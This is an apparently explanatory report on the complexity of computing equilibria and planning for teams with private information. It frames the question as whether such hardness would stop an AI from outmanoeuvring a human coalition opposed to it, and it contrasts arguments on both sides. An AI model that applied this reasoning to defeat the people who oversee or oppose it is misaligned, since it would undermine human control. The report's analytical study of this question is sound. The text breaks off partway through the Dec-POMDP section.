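# Computational hardness of multi-agent planning and whether it limits an AI facing many opponents

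## The question and the ideas it needs

Multi-agent planning is the task of choosing actions well when the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. Game theorists and computer scientists have proved that several versions of this task are computationally hard. Roughly, this means that, at least in the worst cases, the time or memory needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large ones. Many of these proofs depend on conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

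The proofs bear on whether an AI much better at planning than any person could outmanoeuvre a large group of people working against it, or whether the group would have too many possible responses to plan for. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the group is fairly safe, because planning skill brings diminishing returns over long time horizons and among crowds of hard-to-predict agents. The essayist Gwern argues the opposite in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, on the grounds that winning doesn't require perfect plans, so limits on perfect planning leave an AI plenty of room to beat people.

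In this report, a planner is an AI or human trying to choose actions well given how others will act. A coalition is a group of agents who share an aim and have to coordinate, though they may know different things.

### A game worked in numbers

In mathematics, a game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) uses the penalty kick in football as an example. The kicker shoots left or right while the goalkeeper dives left or right. In the table, the first number in each cell is the kicker's payoff and the second is the goalkeeper's.

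| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Kicker shoots right | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The two numbers in each cell add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other side's loss. This is called a zero-sum game.

A strategy is a rule that fixes what a player does after everything that player might have observed. In a game with one simultaneous move there is nothing to observe, so a strategy is just an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Say the kicker shoots right 70% of the time. A keeper who always dives right then expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, and a keeper who always dives left expects −0.4. Diving right is the keeper's best response, meaning a strategy that does as well as possible against the other players' strategies. But the kicker's best response to a keeper who always dives right is to shoot left every time. The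 keeper then does better by diving left, which gives the kicker a reason to switch again. This cycle ends only when both players pick each side half the time. Each then expects 0, and neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every simultaneous-move game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided the players may randomise.

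In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. If the kicker shoots right 52% of the time and the keeper still splits evenly, the keeper could gain 0.04 by always diving right, while the kicker could gain nothing by switching. Their strategies therefore form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.04.

The even split also guarantees the kicker an expected payoff of 0 whatever the keeper does. This kind of guarantee is special to two-player zero-sum games. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. In the version in Aaronson's (2011) *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would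 prefer mutual cooperation. A conflict between an AI and a coalition could easily resemble the prisoner's dilemma more than a penalty kick, since both sides may lose from a fight.

### How the numbers grow

With two players and two actions each, the table has four cells. With n players and two actions each, it has 2ⁿ cells. Each cell holds one payoff per player, so writing the game down takes n × 2ⁿ numbers.

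| Players | Cells | Payoffs to write down |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 32 billion |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 1.27 × 10³² |

A large server could hold the table for 30 players. For 100 players, a machine reading a billion billion cells every second would need about 40,000 years to read the whole table.

Longer games have a similar effect even with few players, because a strategy has to cover everything a player might see. A player who receives five yes-or-no signals before choosing between two actions could see 32 different sequences. A strategy picks an action for each sequence, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible strategies. Ten signals give 1,024 sequences and around 10³⁰⁸ strategies. Daskalakis and colleagues note that chess fits the two-player framework if each player's "action" is a complete map from positions to moves,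 but they add that this is not much help for analysing chess.

The number of combinations alone doesn't show that 100 opponents are too many for any planner. Many large games have short descriptions. If each of 100 players has two actions, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of three neighbours, 16 numbers per player describe the payoffs, or 1,600 in all. A planner also doesn't always have to visit every combination. If it knows how 99 opponents randomise and can work out its own payoff for any single combination of their actions, it can estimate the value of one of its own actions by drawing 10,000 combinations at random and averaging the payoffs. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the typical error is 0.01 or less. Showing that a planning problem is intractable requires a proof that no shortcut of this sort exists, which is the subject of computational complexity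 theory.

### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theory measures how the resources for solving a problem grow with n, the size of the input. The usual measure is worst-case complexity, which [*]*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*

A 2021 source defines worst-case complexity as the maximum amount of resources that any input of size n requires. A problem is hard in the worst case if every algorithm for it is slow on some inputs of each large size. "Slow" here means slower than any polynomial, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.27 × 10³⁰, which is also the number of cells in the 100-player table.

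Theorists usually prove that a problem is hard by reduction, which means translating another problem into it. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can be translated into the problem of satisfying a logical formula. Each country gets three yes-or-no variables, "this country is red", "green" and "blue", and the formula requires that every country has at least one colour and that no two neighbours share one. Any assignment that makes the formula true gives a legal colouring, and if there is no such assignment, there is no legal colouring. A fast method for satisfying logical formulas would therefore also give a fast method for colouring maps, so satisfying formulas is at least as hard as colouring. To prove a planning problem hard, a theorist translates a problem already believed to be hard into the planning problem.

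Complexity theorists sort problems into classes, and four of them matter here.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Multiplying two n-digit numbers is one, since the school method takes about n² steps.

NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. Sudoku is a familiar example. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

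PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that deciding whether a player can force a win in Othello, on boards of growing size, is one of the hardest problems in this class. A program can follow one line of play to the end, note the result and reuse the memory for the next line. It may therefore have to search the whole tree of possibilities, but it never has to store it all at once.

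NEXP (or NEXPTIME) contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Writing a solution down may itself take exponential space. For example, suppose an opponent sends 20 yes-or-no signals to one player and another 20 to a teammate. The teammates can't talk, and each must reply by setting a row of switches. Rules determine which combinations of signals and switches win, and the problem is to decide whether any plan always wins. A candidate plan is two lists of about a million replies each, and checking it naively means going through about 1.1 trillion combinations of signals.

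*Constraint Logic*, a framework for classifying games by difficulty, matches these classes to kinds of games. For games of bounded length, P corresponds to simulations with no player, NP to one-player puzzles, PSPACE to two-player games, and NEXP to team games with imperfect information. Without that bound, the team problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it on every input. *Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning* reports the same pattern for a different family of games.

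Adding opponents does not by itself move a game into a harder complexity class. If everyone can see the whole board and the question is whether one player can force a win, the others can do no worse to that player than act as a single opponent, so the game is effectively a two-player one. The jump to NEXP comes from teammates having different information.

The classes also differ in how certain their hardness is. Each class contains those before it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than P, so the hardest problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm. They conjecture the same about the hardest problems in NP and PSPACE but haven't proved it. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%.

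### What a hardness proof leaves out

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, is NP-hard. *Complexity no Bar to AI* recounts that people have still solved instances with up to 85,900 cities, and have found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. These results are consistent with NP-hardness because a worst-case proof concerns exact answers on the hardest inputs, whereas these were particular inputs and the world tour was approximate. Fortnow acknowledges on the blog Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers work fine on the problems people care about.

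Almost all complexity theorists also believe that some NP problems are hard on average, Aaronson points out, and modern cryptography depends on this being true. Approximation can be hard too. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a range of optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*. Each problem has to be studied separately to find out whether typical cases are easy or a rough answer is easy to compute.

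Hardness proofs also describe how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, but real contests have a fixed size, such as the 64 squares of a chessboard or the number of members in a coalition. Aaronson gives a deliberately silly comparison between an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The exponential algorithm is much more practical, because its formula gives about 1.01 at n = 1,000,000, whereas the polynomial formula already gives a number with over 3,000 digits at n = 2. Algorithms like these are rare in practice, so theorists are comfortable treating polynomial as fast and exponential as slow.

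Complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed. Suppose one planner computes a million times faster than another. On a problem that takes n² steps, it can handle inputs a thousand times larger in the same time. On a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, it can increase n by only about 20, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. This is the best short argument that hardness narrows the gap between an AI and its opponents. But the argument is only about input size, and a problem's complexity class doesn't determine how much those extra 20 units would help in an actual conflict.

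### Three problems that are easy to confuse

The theorems about strategic hardness concern three different tasks, and each limits a planner in a different way.

Finding an equilibrium means computing a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Researchers classify the hardness of this problem using PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. This hardness limits a planner that wants to predict which strategies a group of rational players will settle on, but it may matter less to a planner that only wants to win. Outside two-player zero-sum games, playing one's part of an equilibrium carries no general guarantee, and a game often has several equilibria, so the other players may be playing a different one.

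Planning for a team means choosing strategies for several agents who share a goal but see different things. Researchers usually model this as a Dec-POMDP (a decentralised, partially observable Markov decision process). The NEXP results apply to this problem, and they affect whoever has to coordinate. That could include an AI acting through many copies that communicate poorly, but it also includes the human coalition, whose members share information far more slowly than computers do. Anyone who argues that team hardness protects humans has to explain why it doesn't hinder the humans too.

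Finding a best response means taking the opponents' strategies as given and computing the best reply. In the penalty kick, this took two lines of arithmetic. In a long contest with hidden information, it becomes a planning problem in which the opponents are part of an environment that the planner only partly observes. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to what an AI would do if it had studied a coalition and set out to exploit its habits. Hardness here means that the planner could know exactly how every opponent behaves and still be unable to compute the best way to exploit that behavior. It could settle for a good reply instead, which might be enough against slower planners.

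## Proofs that equilibria are hard to compute

A planner facing a group of rational players might first try to predict which strategies they will settle on. Game theory's standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to compute even with two players, unless the game is zero-sum. Theorists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but such a proof is almost certainly impossible here, so they needed a new complexity class to prove that finding an equilibrium is hard.

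### Why the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, as Aaronson points out, so the only difficulty is finding one. Map colouring, by contrast, is hard partly because some maps have no legal colouring.

In *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, Goldberg (2011) retells an argument by Nimrod Megiddo. Suppose we could translate any logical formula into a game so that any equilibrium of the game reveals whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. Normally, there is no short way to convince a sceptic that a formula has no satisfying assignment. But the game always has an equilibrium, so you could give the sceptic one. The sceptic would check that it is an equilibrium and decode it to confirm that the formula has no satisfying assignment. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short, easily checked proof of its unsatisfiability,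 which complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

The argument fails if the planner needs an equilibrium that guarantees one or both players a certain payoff. Goldberg notes that finding one is NP-complete, since such an equilibrium may not exist.

### The end of a line

Goldberg illustrates this kind of problem with a maze that has a single entrance. If you walk in, you must eventually reach a fork or a dead end, because a corridor can't go on forever. You therefore know a solution exists before you start looking. Finding it is easy in a maze small enough to draw. It becomes difficult when the maze is exponentially large and you have only a short program that describes the walls near any given point.

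Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in the 1990s using a cleaner version of the maze, the End-of-Line problem. One short program, S, maps each string of n bits to a proposed successor, and another, P, maps each string to a proposed predecessor. An arrow runs from v to w whenever S(v) = w and P(w) = v. Each string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The all-zeros string has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. That line must stop somewhere, because there are finitely many strings and it can't return to one without giving that string an extra incoming arrow. The task is to find any string, other than all zeros, where a line starts or stops.

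With two bits there are four strings, and the arrows might run 00 → 01 → 11 → 10. The programs then give S(00) = 01, S(01) = 11 and S(11) = 10. The line ends at 10, so S(10) = 10, while P(10) = 11. A single calculation confirms this, since going forward from 10 and then back gives P(S(10)) = 11, not 10. Finding that end took three steps from 00. With 100 bits, the line could pass through about 1.27 × 10³⁰ strings while the programs stay short. Following the arrows still works in principle, but nobody knows a general way to jump ahead.

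PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to End-of-Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line also reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for either would give one for the other. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness, because if P = NP then everything in PPAD is easy, but PPAD could be easy even if P ≠ NP. Goldberg acknowledges this and adds that researchers had found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones. The main reason to believe PPAD-complete problems are hard is that the circuits S and P can be arbitrary, and nobody has a fast general method for working out what an arbitrary circuit does.

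### From a line to a game

In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Their proof that the problem belongs to PPAD draws heavily on Nash's existence proof, which defines a continuous function that shifts each dissatisfied player's strategy slightly towards better actions. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and a set of strategies that Nash's function leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. One can find such a point approximately by dividing the space into tiny cells and following a line from cell to cell, which is an End-of-Line problem.

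The harder part of the proof is the reduction in the other direction, which turns any End-of-Line problem into a game whose equilibria can be used to find the end of a line.

The proof turns the End-of-Line problem into a problem of finding a fixed point. Thin strips, red along one edge and yellow along the other, trace the problem's lines across a square divided into a very fine grid, which is otherwise black. Each colour stands for a direction in which a function moves points. Where colours meet, the function blends their directions, and these can cancel, leaving a point where it is, only where all three colours meet. Along a strip, black touches red on one side and yellow on the other, so all three meet only at the strip's ends. The known starting point is placed on the boundary of the square so that it creates no solution. Anyone who finds a fixed point of this function has therefore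 found an end of a line. In two dimensions strips sometimes have to cross, which takes an extra trick, so Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou used a three-dimensional cube, where strips can pass over one another.

The extra dimensions make the search harder. If the whole numbers from 0 to a million are each coloured red or black, with 0 red and a million black, you can find a place where the colour changes in about 20 checks by repeatedly checking the middle number and keeping the half whose ends have different colours. Goldberg points out that no such halving works on a two-dimensional grid. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that, for algorithms that can only evaluate the function at chosen points, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy.

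A circuit can compute the function using a few kinds of gates that add, multiply and compare numbers between 0 and 1.

Each number in the circuit gets its own player with two actions, "stop" and "go", and the player's probability of going represents the number. The payoffs ensure that the arithmetic is correct in any equilibrium. Suppose player x goes with probability 0.5, player y goes with probability 0.6, and player z should represent their product, 0.3. A fourth player, w, earns 1 for stopping if x and y both go, and earns 1 for going if z goes. So w expects 0.3 from stopping and z's probability from going. Player z earns 1 for doing the opposite of w. If z went with probability 0.4, w would prefer to go, so z would want to stop every time, and 0.4 couldn't be part of an equilibrium. If z went with probability 0.2, w would prefer to stop, so z would want to go every time. The same reasoning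 rules out every probability except 0.3.

Other payoffs produce addition and comparison. The comparison gadget's output is arbitrary when its two inputs are equal. This flaw is unavoidable, because without it one could build a game with no equilibrium, which would contradict Nash's theorem. The proof works around the flaw by evaluating the function at many nearby points and averaging the results. Finally, the players who hold the input coordinates get payoffs for copying the output coordinates. In equilibrium the input equals the output, so the players' probabilities give a fixed point.

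This game has a player for every gate, and each player's payoff depends on only a few others. The last step replaces these gate-players with a small number of representatives, none of whom acts for two gate-players who affect each other. Each representative picks one of the gate-players it acts for and chooses an action for that player. A high-stakes side game, similar to rock-paper-scissors, forces the representatives to pick each of their gate-players equally often.

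*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts how two separate proofs reduced the number of players from four to three but left two-player games open. There was some reason to expect two-player games to be easier, since their equilibria always have rational probabilities when the payoffs are rational, which isn't true of three-player games. Chen and Deng noticed that the construction doesn't need gates that multiply two computed numbers, as long as it can multiply a number by a constant, and that two players are enough to simulate the remaining gates. Chen, Deng and Teng then showed that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when ε shrinks only as one over a polynomial in the number of actions. The earlier proofs needed exponentially small ε. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the final construction as a two-player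 game in which every equilibrium simulates the End-of-Line circuits gate by gate.

So the hardness doesn't come from crowds. One opponent is enough, provided the opponent's gain isn't always the planner's loss.

### Exact equilibria with three or more players

Nash described a simple three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. No computer can write these out in full as decimals or fractions, so exact equilibria fall outside PPAD. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for such problems. It covers finding an exact fixed point of a function built from ordinary arithmetic, including multiplication and division. Shimizu (2026) explains in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* that their central result is that computing an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. They also proved that restricting FIXP to functions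 made of straight pieces gives exactly PPAD, which fits with Chen and Deng's discovery that two-player games don't need general multiplication.

An approximate equilibrium can be far from any true one. Etessami and Yannakakis found three-player games with an ε-equilibrium, for exponentially small ε, that is as far from every true equilibrium as two sets of probabilities can be. Finding a point near a true equilibrium is a different problem from finding an ε-equilibrium, and apparently a harder one. It is at least as hard as deciding which of two sums of square roots is larger, a problem that nobody has shown to be in NP.

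This probably matters little for a planner. In an ε-equilibrium with tiny ε, players have almost nothing to gain by switching strategies, however far it is from an exact equilibrium. It matters more how large ε has to be before the problem becomes easy.

### Approximate equilibria with a few players

From here on, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so in an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1, no player can gain more than a tenth of the full range by changing only their own strategy.

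Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only a few actions. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, gives the number as proportional to (log N)/ε², where N is the number of actions available to each player. The proof relies on sampling, as an opinion poll does. It starts from an exact equilibrium, which exists even though nobody has found it. It draws k actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy and has each player choose evenly among their k draws. If k is large enough, the payoff of each of the opponent's N actions changes by at most ε/2 when the sample replaces the original strategy. Every action in a player's sample was a best response to the opponent's original strategy. Against the opponent's sample, it earns at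 most ε/2 less and any alternative earns at most ε/2 more, so neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

A standard bound on sampling errors shows that k just above 2 ln(4N)/ε² is enough. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,040 draws per player. An algorithm can then check every possible pair of samples, at least one of which must work. This takes time N^O((log N)/ε²), or N^O(log N) for fixed ε, which is called quasi-polynomial and grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. At N = 1,000, N³ is a billion, N^log₂N is about 10³⁰, and 2^N is about 10³⁰¹. The search is hopeless in practice, as the number of possible samples in the million-action example has thousands of digits. But the algorithm's existence makes it very unlikely that finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game for fixed ε is PPAD-complete, because if it were, every problem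 in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that one can't do much better, assuming PPAD-ETH, the unproved conjecture that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time. Under that assumption, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game takes roughly N^log N time for some fixed ε. The proof turns an End-of-Line problem of size n into a game with about 2^√n actions. Ignoring lower-order factors, a problem of size 100 becomes a game with N = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions, and N^log N is 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰. An algorithm much faster than N^log N would therefore solve End-of-Line faster than the conjecture allows. Golowich extended this to the case where ε shrinks as the game grows. Under PPAD-ETH and a related statement called PCP-for-PPAD, the 1/ε² in the exponent is also close to the best possible,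 so halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the exponent.

Rubinstein's ε is an unspecified and presumably tiny constant, so the theorem does not rule out fast algorithms that guarantee a larger ε. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best polynomial-time algorithms guarantee an ε of about 0.3095 for two players and about 0.5 for three. For k players, a simple algorithm guarantees 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 with ten players. Better guarantees exist, but they also approach 1 as the number of players grows, and a guarantee of 1 is worthless because any strategies meet it.

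In October 2026, Deng and colleagues proved, assuming PPAD-ETH, that for any ε below 1, even 0.99, there is some constant number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes more than polynomial time.

The proof turns a game G whose approximate equilibria are hard to find into a bigger game H where even very rough approximations are hard to find. Each player of H submits a list of action combinations from G, one for each of many rounds. In each round, a filter compares the combinations with the average play of the whole group and marks down lists whose combinations would do badly in G against that average. A player earns 1 if their list gets through every round without a markdown, and 0 otherwise. The filter removes a fixed fraction of the total weight each round, so after many rounds the average payoff is close to 0. If nearly all of the surviving combinations in some round are about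 as good as possible against the average, then the average is an approximate equilibrium of G and can be computed directly from the players' strategies. If this never happens, a list made of the best combination in every round would almost certainly survive and earn close to 1, so every player could gain nearly 1 by switching to it. Any set of strategies for H in which no player can gain nearly 1 by switching therefore reveals an approximate equilibrium of G.

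The result also holds under a much looser definition of success. With enough players, it is hard to find strategies that bring even 1% of the players within 0.99 of the best they could do. But the lower bound is quasi-polynomial, like Rubinstein's, and the hard games are artificial. The number of players needed may also be large for any given ε.

### Approximate equilibria in large crowds

As the number of players grows, a full payoff table becomes too big to write down, so theorists study games with short descriptions. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays its own small game, each player must use the same action in all of their games, and their payoffs are added up. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2015) proves that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some fixed ε, even in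 games that are both graphical and polymatrix, with two actions and three neighbours per player. The quasi-polynomial algorithm for two-player games doesn't apply here, and if PPAD-ETH holds, solving these many-player games takes much more time.

Again the constant was tiny and unspecified. In *PURE-CIRCUIT*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the earlier work did not rule out a fast algorithm with an error of 0.001, which would be accurate enough for almost anyone. They proved hardness for much larger errors by starting from a problem called Pure-Circuit, in which every wire in a logical circuit carries 0, 1 or garbage, and the circuit may contain loops. With ordinary logic gates alone the problem would be trivial, because putting garbage on every wire would satisfy them all. The problem therefore adds a gate called PURIFY, with one input and two outputs. If the input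 is 0 or 1, both outputs must match it, and if the input is garbage, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete. A game that simulates such a circuit only has to distinguish 0 from 1, so it can tolerate large errors.

For polymatrix games this gave hardness for every ε below 0.088. A stricter notion, the well-supported equilibrium, requires every action that a player ever uses to be within ε of the best one. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding one is hard below 1/3 and gave a fast algorithm at 1/3 for games with two actions per player, which settles the two-action case. They also showed that generalised circuits, the arithmetic problem behind many earlier proofs, are hard below 0.1. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, October 2026) then proved that the circuit problem is PPAD-complete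 for every constant error below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards.

Graphical games with two actions per player have the clearest threshold, at 1/2. If every player tosses a fair coin, each gets the average of what their two actions would earn. Switching to the better action gains half the difference between the two, which is at most 1/2 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Deng and colleagues report that later work based on Pure-Circuit proved it PPAD-hard to find strategies that limit every player's possible gain to any constant below 1/2. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant than coin tossing does, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

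### Equilibria with a trusted signal

For decades, game theorists' standard answer to this difficulty was to use a correlated equilibrium instead. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action from a trusted signal, and nobody gains by departing from the recommendation while the others follow theirs. The usual example is a traffic light, which shows green to one driver and red to the other, and neither wants to disobey. If the payoffs are given as an explicit table, linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden extended this result to many games that have short descriptions and large numbers of players.

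Their method works only when each player has a manageable number of strategies. Players in long or complicated contests have too many, since ten yes-or-no signals are enough to give a player about 10³⁰⁸. In October 2026, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that when strategy spaces are this large, finding a correlated equilibrium can be PPAD-hard, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

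In their basic construction, two players each choose a point with d coordinates between 0 and 1. The first player wants to match the second's point, and the second wants to match f of the first's point, where f is a function whose fixed points are hard to find. Without a signal, the only stable outcome is a fixed point of f. With a signal, the players can spread their choices over many points, and the equilibrium yields only what Anagnostides and colleagues call a fixed set, a finite collection of points in which each is a weighted average of the points that f produces from the collection. A fixed set seems much easier to find than a fixed point, so they run several copies of f side by side, each moving points a different fraction of the way toward where f would send them. A collection that is fixed under all of these copies at once must contain something close to a true fixed point of f.

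The theorem applies to algorithms that list the combinations of strategies the signal may recommend, where the list has at most d^C entries for any constant C chosen beforehand. The precision must be finer than d^−c, where c depends on C. It has to be fine compared with the length of the list, because following a single point through about 1/ε applications of f gives a fixed set with error ε. For another family of games, where payoffs are sums of products of the players' choices, the proof covers exponentially fine precision. Anagnostides and colleagues extend it to polynomial precision only by assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. They chose not to rely on OpenAI's announced proof of the conjecture until human experts had verified it.

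A month later Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, studied games written as trees of moves, such as poker. They showed that finding an exact correlated equilibrium in such a game is in PPAD for any number of players. For two players, the problem is PPAD-complete if the list of recommendations must stay within bounds that grow roughly with the square of the game's size. It is not known whether the problem remains hard without a limit on the list.

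This kind of hardness would affect a coalition whose members have partly conflicting interests and need a coordinator's advice to be worth following. It matters less for a coalition with a fully shared aim, because its members have no reason to depart from the best joint plan. Their difficulty is computing that plan when they know different things.

### How much players would have to ask and tell

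The results so far assume that PPAD is hard. Other theorems don't need this assumption, because they bound the number of questions or messages instead of computing steps. In one setting, an algorithm can learn about the game only by asking what each player would earn under a chosen combination of actions. Rubinstein's 2016 paper shows that with n players, such an algorithm needs a number of questions exponential in n to find an ε-equilibrium, for some fixed ε. This holds even if a small fraction of the players may behave arbitrarily. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved a similar bound on communication. If each player initially knows only their own payoffs, the players must exchange exponentially many bits in the worst case to reach an approximate equilibrium.

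The communication bound also applies to trial and error, because players who adjust to each other's moves exchange information through those moves. It therefore limits how fast any group could reach equilibrium by learning.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when an algorithm can easily get the information it needs. Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth showed that if a game has a short description, a polynomial number of questions is enough to find an ε-equilibrium, but as Rubinstein's 2015 paper notes, the computation is still hard in such games. For correlated equilibria with a fixed error, Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan found that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many questions, while randomised ones need only polynomially many. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that when players have many strategies, even randomised algorithms can need a number of questions that is nearly exponential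 in d. This holds even with two players, under the same limits on list length and precision.

### Which equilibrium to play

A planner that could compute equilibria instantly would still have to decide which one to use. Goldberg illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters get 8 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 regardless, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. In one equilibrium both hunt stag, in another both hunt hare, and in a third each hunts stag with probability 1/8.

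Theorists have proposed many criteria for selecting plausible equilibria, and adding one can make the search harder. One criterion uses the index, a number that is +1 or −1 for each equilibrium of a typical two-player game and is linked to whether the equilibrium is stable when players adjust their behaviour. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is equivalent to an End-of-Line problem in which only the end of a line counts as a solution, not the start of another line. The resulting class, PPADS, contains PPAD, but nobody knows whether it is strictly harder.

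With three or more players, players can do worse if they pick different equilibria, as in the Lemonade Stand game. Three sellers simultaneously choose among twelve spots around a circular lake, numbered like the hours on a clock. Each earns the distance, in spots, to the nearest rival, so sellers who share a spot earn 0. If they stand at 12, 4 and 8, each earns 4 and nobody can do better by moving alone. The same is true at 1, 5 and 9, at 2, 6 and 10, and at 3, 7 and 11. The three sellers can be arranged in six ways on each of these four sets of spots, so there are 24 equilibria of this kind.

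Suppose each seller computes an equilibrium correctly but separately. One finds the layout 12-4-8 and takes 12, another finds 1-5-9 and takes 1, and the last finds 2-6-10 and takes 2. Each has played their part of a valid equilibrium, but the three end up side by side and earn 1 each. If each seller picks one of the 24 at random, the chance that their choices fit together is 1 in 72, and a seller earns about 2 on average instead of 4. Everyone choosing a spot at random is also an equilibrium, but a poor one. Rivals who can predict where a seller will stand can leave that seller with nothing by standing in the same place.

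None of this can happen in a two-player zero-sum game like the penalty kick, where an equilibrium strategy comes with a guarantee. In the lemonade game, more computing power wouldn't help a seller who doesn't know where the others will stand. A planner facing a coalition would often have the same problem.

Such a planner therefore probably doesn't need an equilibrium. It would want one mainly to predict what the others will do, and the hardness results make that prediction less reliable. Rubinstein (2017), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, argues that if a purpose-built central algorithm can't find an equilibrium, self-interested agents acting separately are even less likely to reach one. The humans in a coalition would face the same hardness results as the AI, with far less computing power. In the hard cases they probably wouldn't be at an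 equilibrium, so some of them would be making choices they could improve on. Whether the planner could benefit from those mistakes depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's mistakes can only help the other, but in a game with many players they may help somebody else or nobody.

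## Proofs about teams whose members see different things

A coalition whose members all want the same thing and trust one another completely needs only the best joint plan, not an equilibrium. If they also saw the same things, they could act as a single player, but when they see different things, finding the best joint plan becomes extremely hard. Some proofs of this don't depend on any unproved conjecture.

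### The model and the number of plans

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues set out the standard model, the Dec-POMDP, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). It consists of:

- a finite set of states the world can be in, with a known starting state
- a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations for each agent
- a table with the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions
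- a table with the probability of each combination of observations after each such move
- a reward for each move, which the whole team shares
- a horizon, which is the number of steps the team acts for

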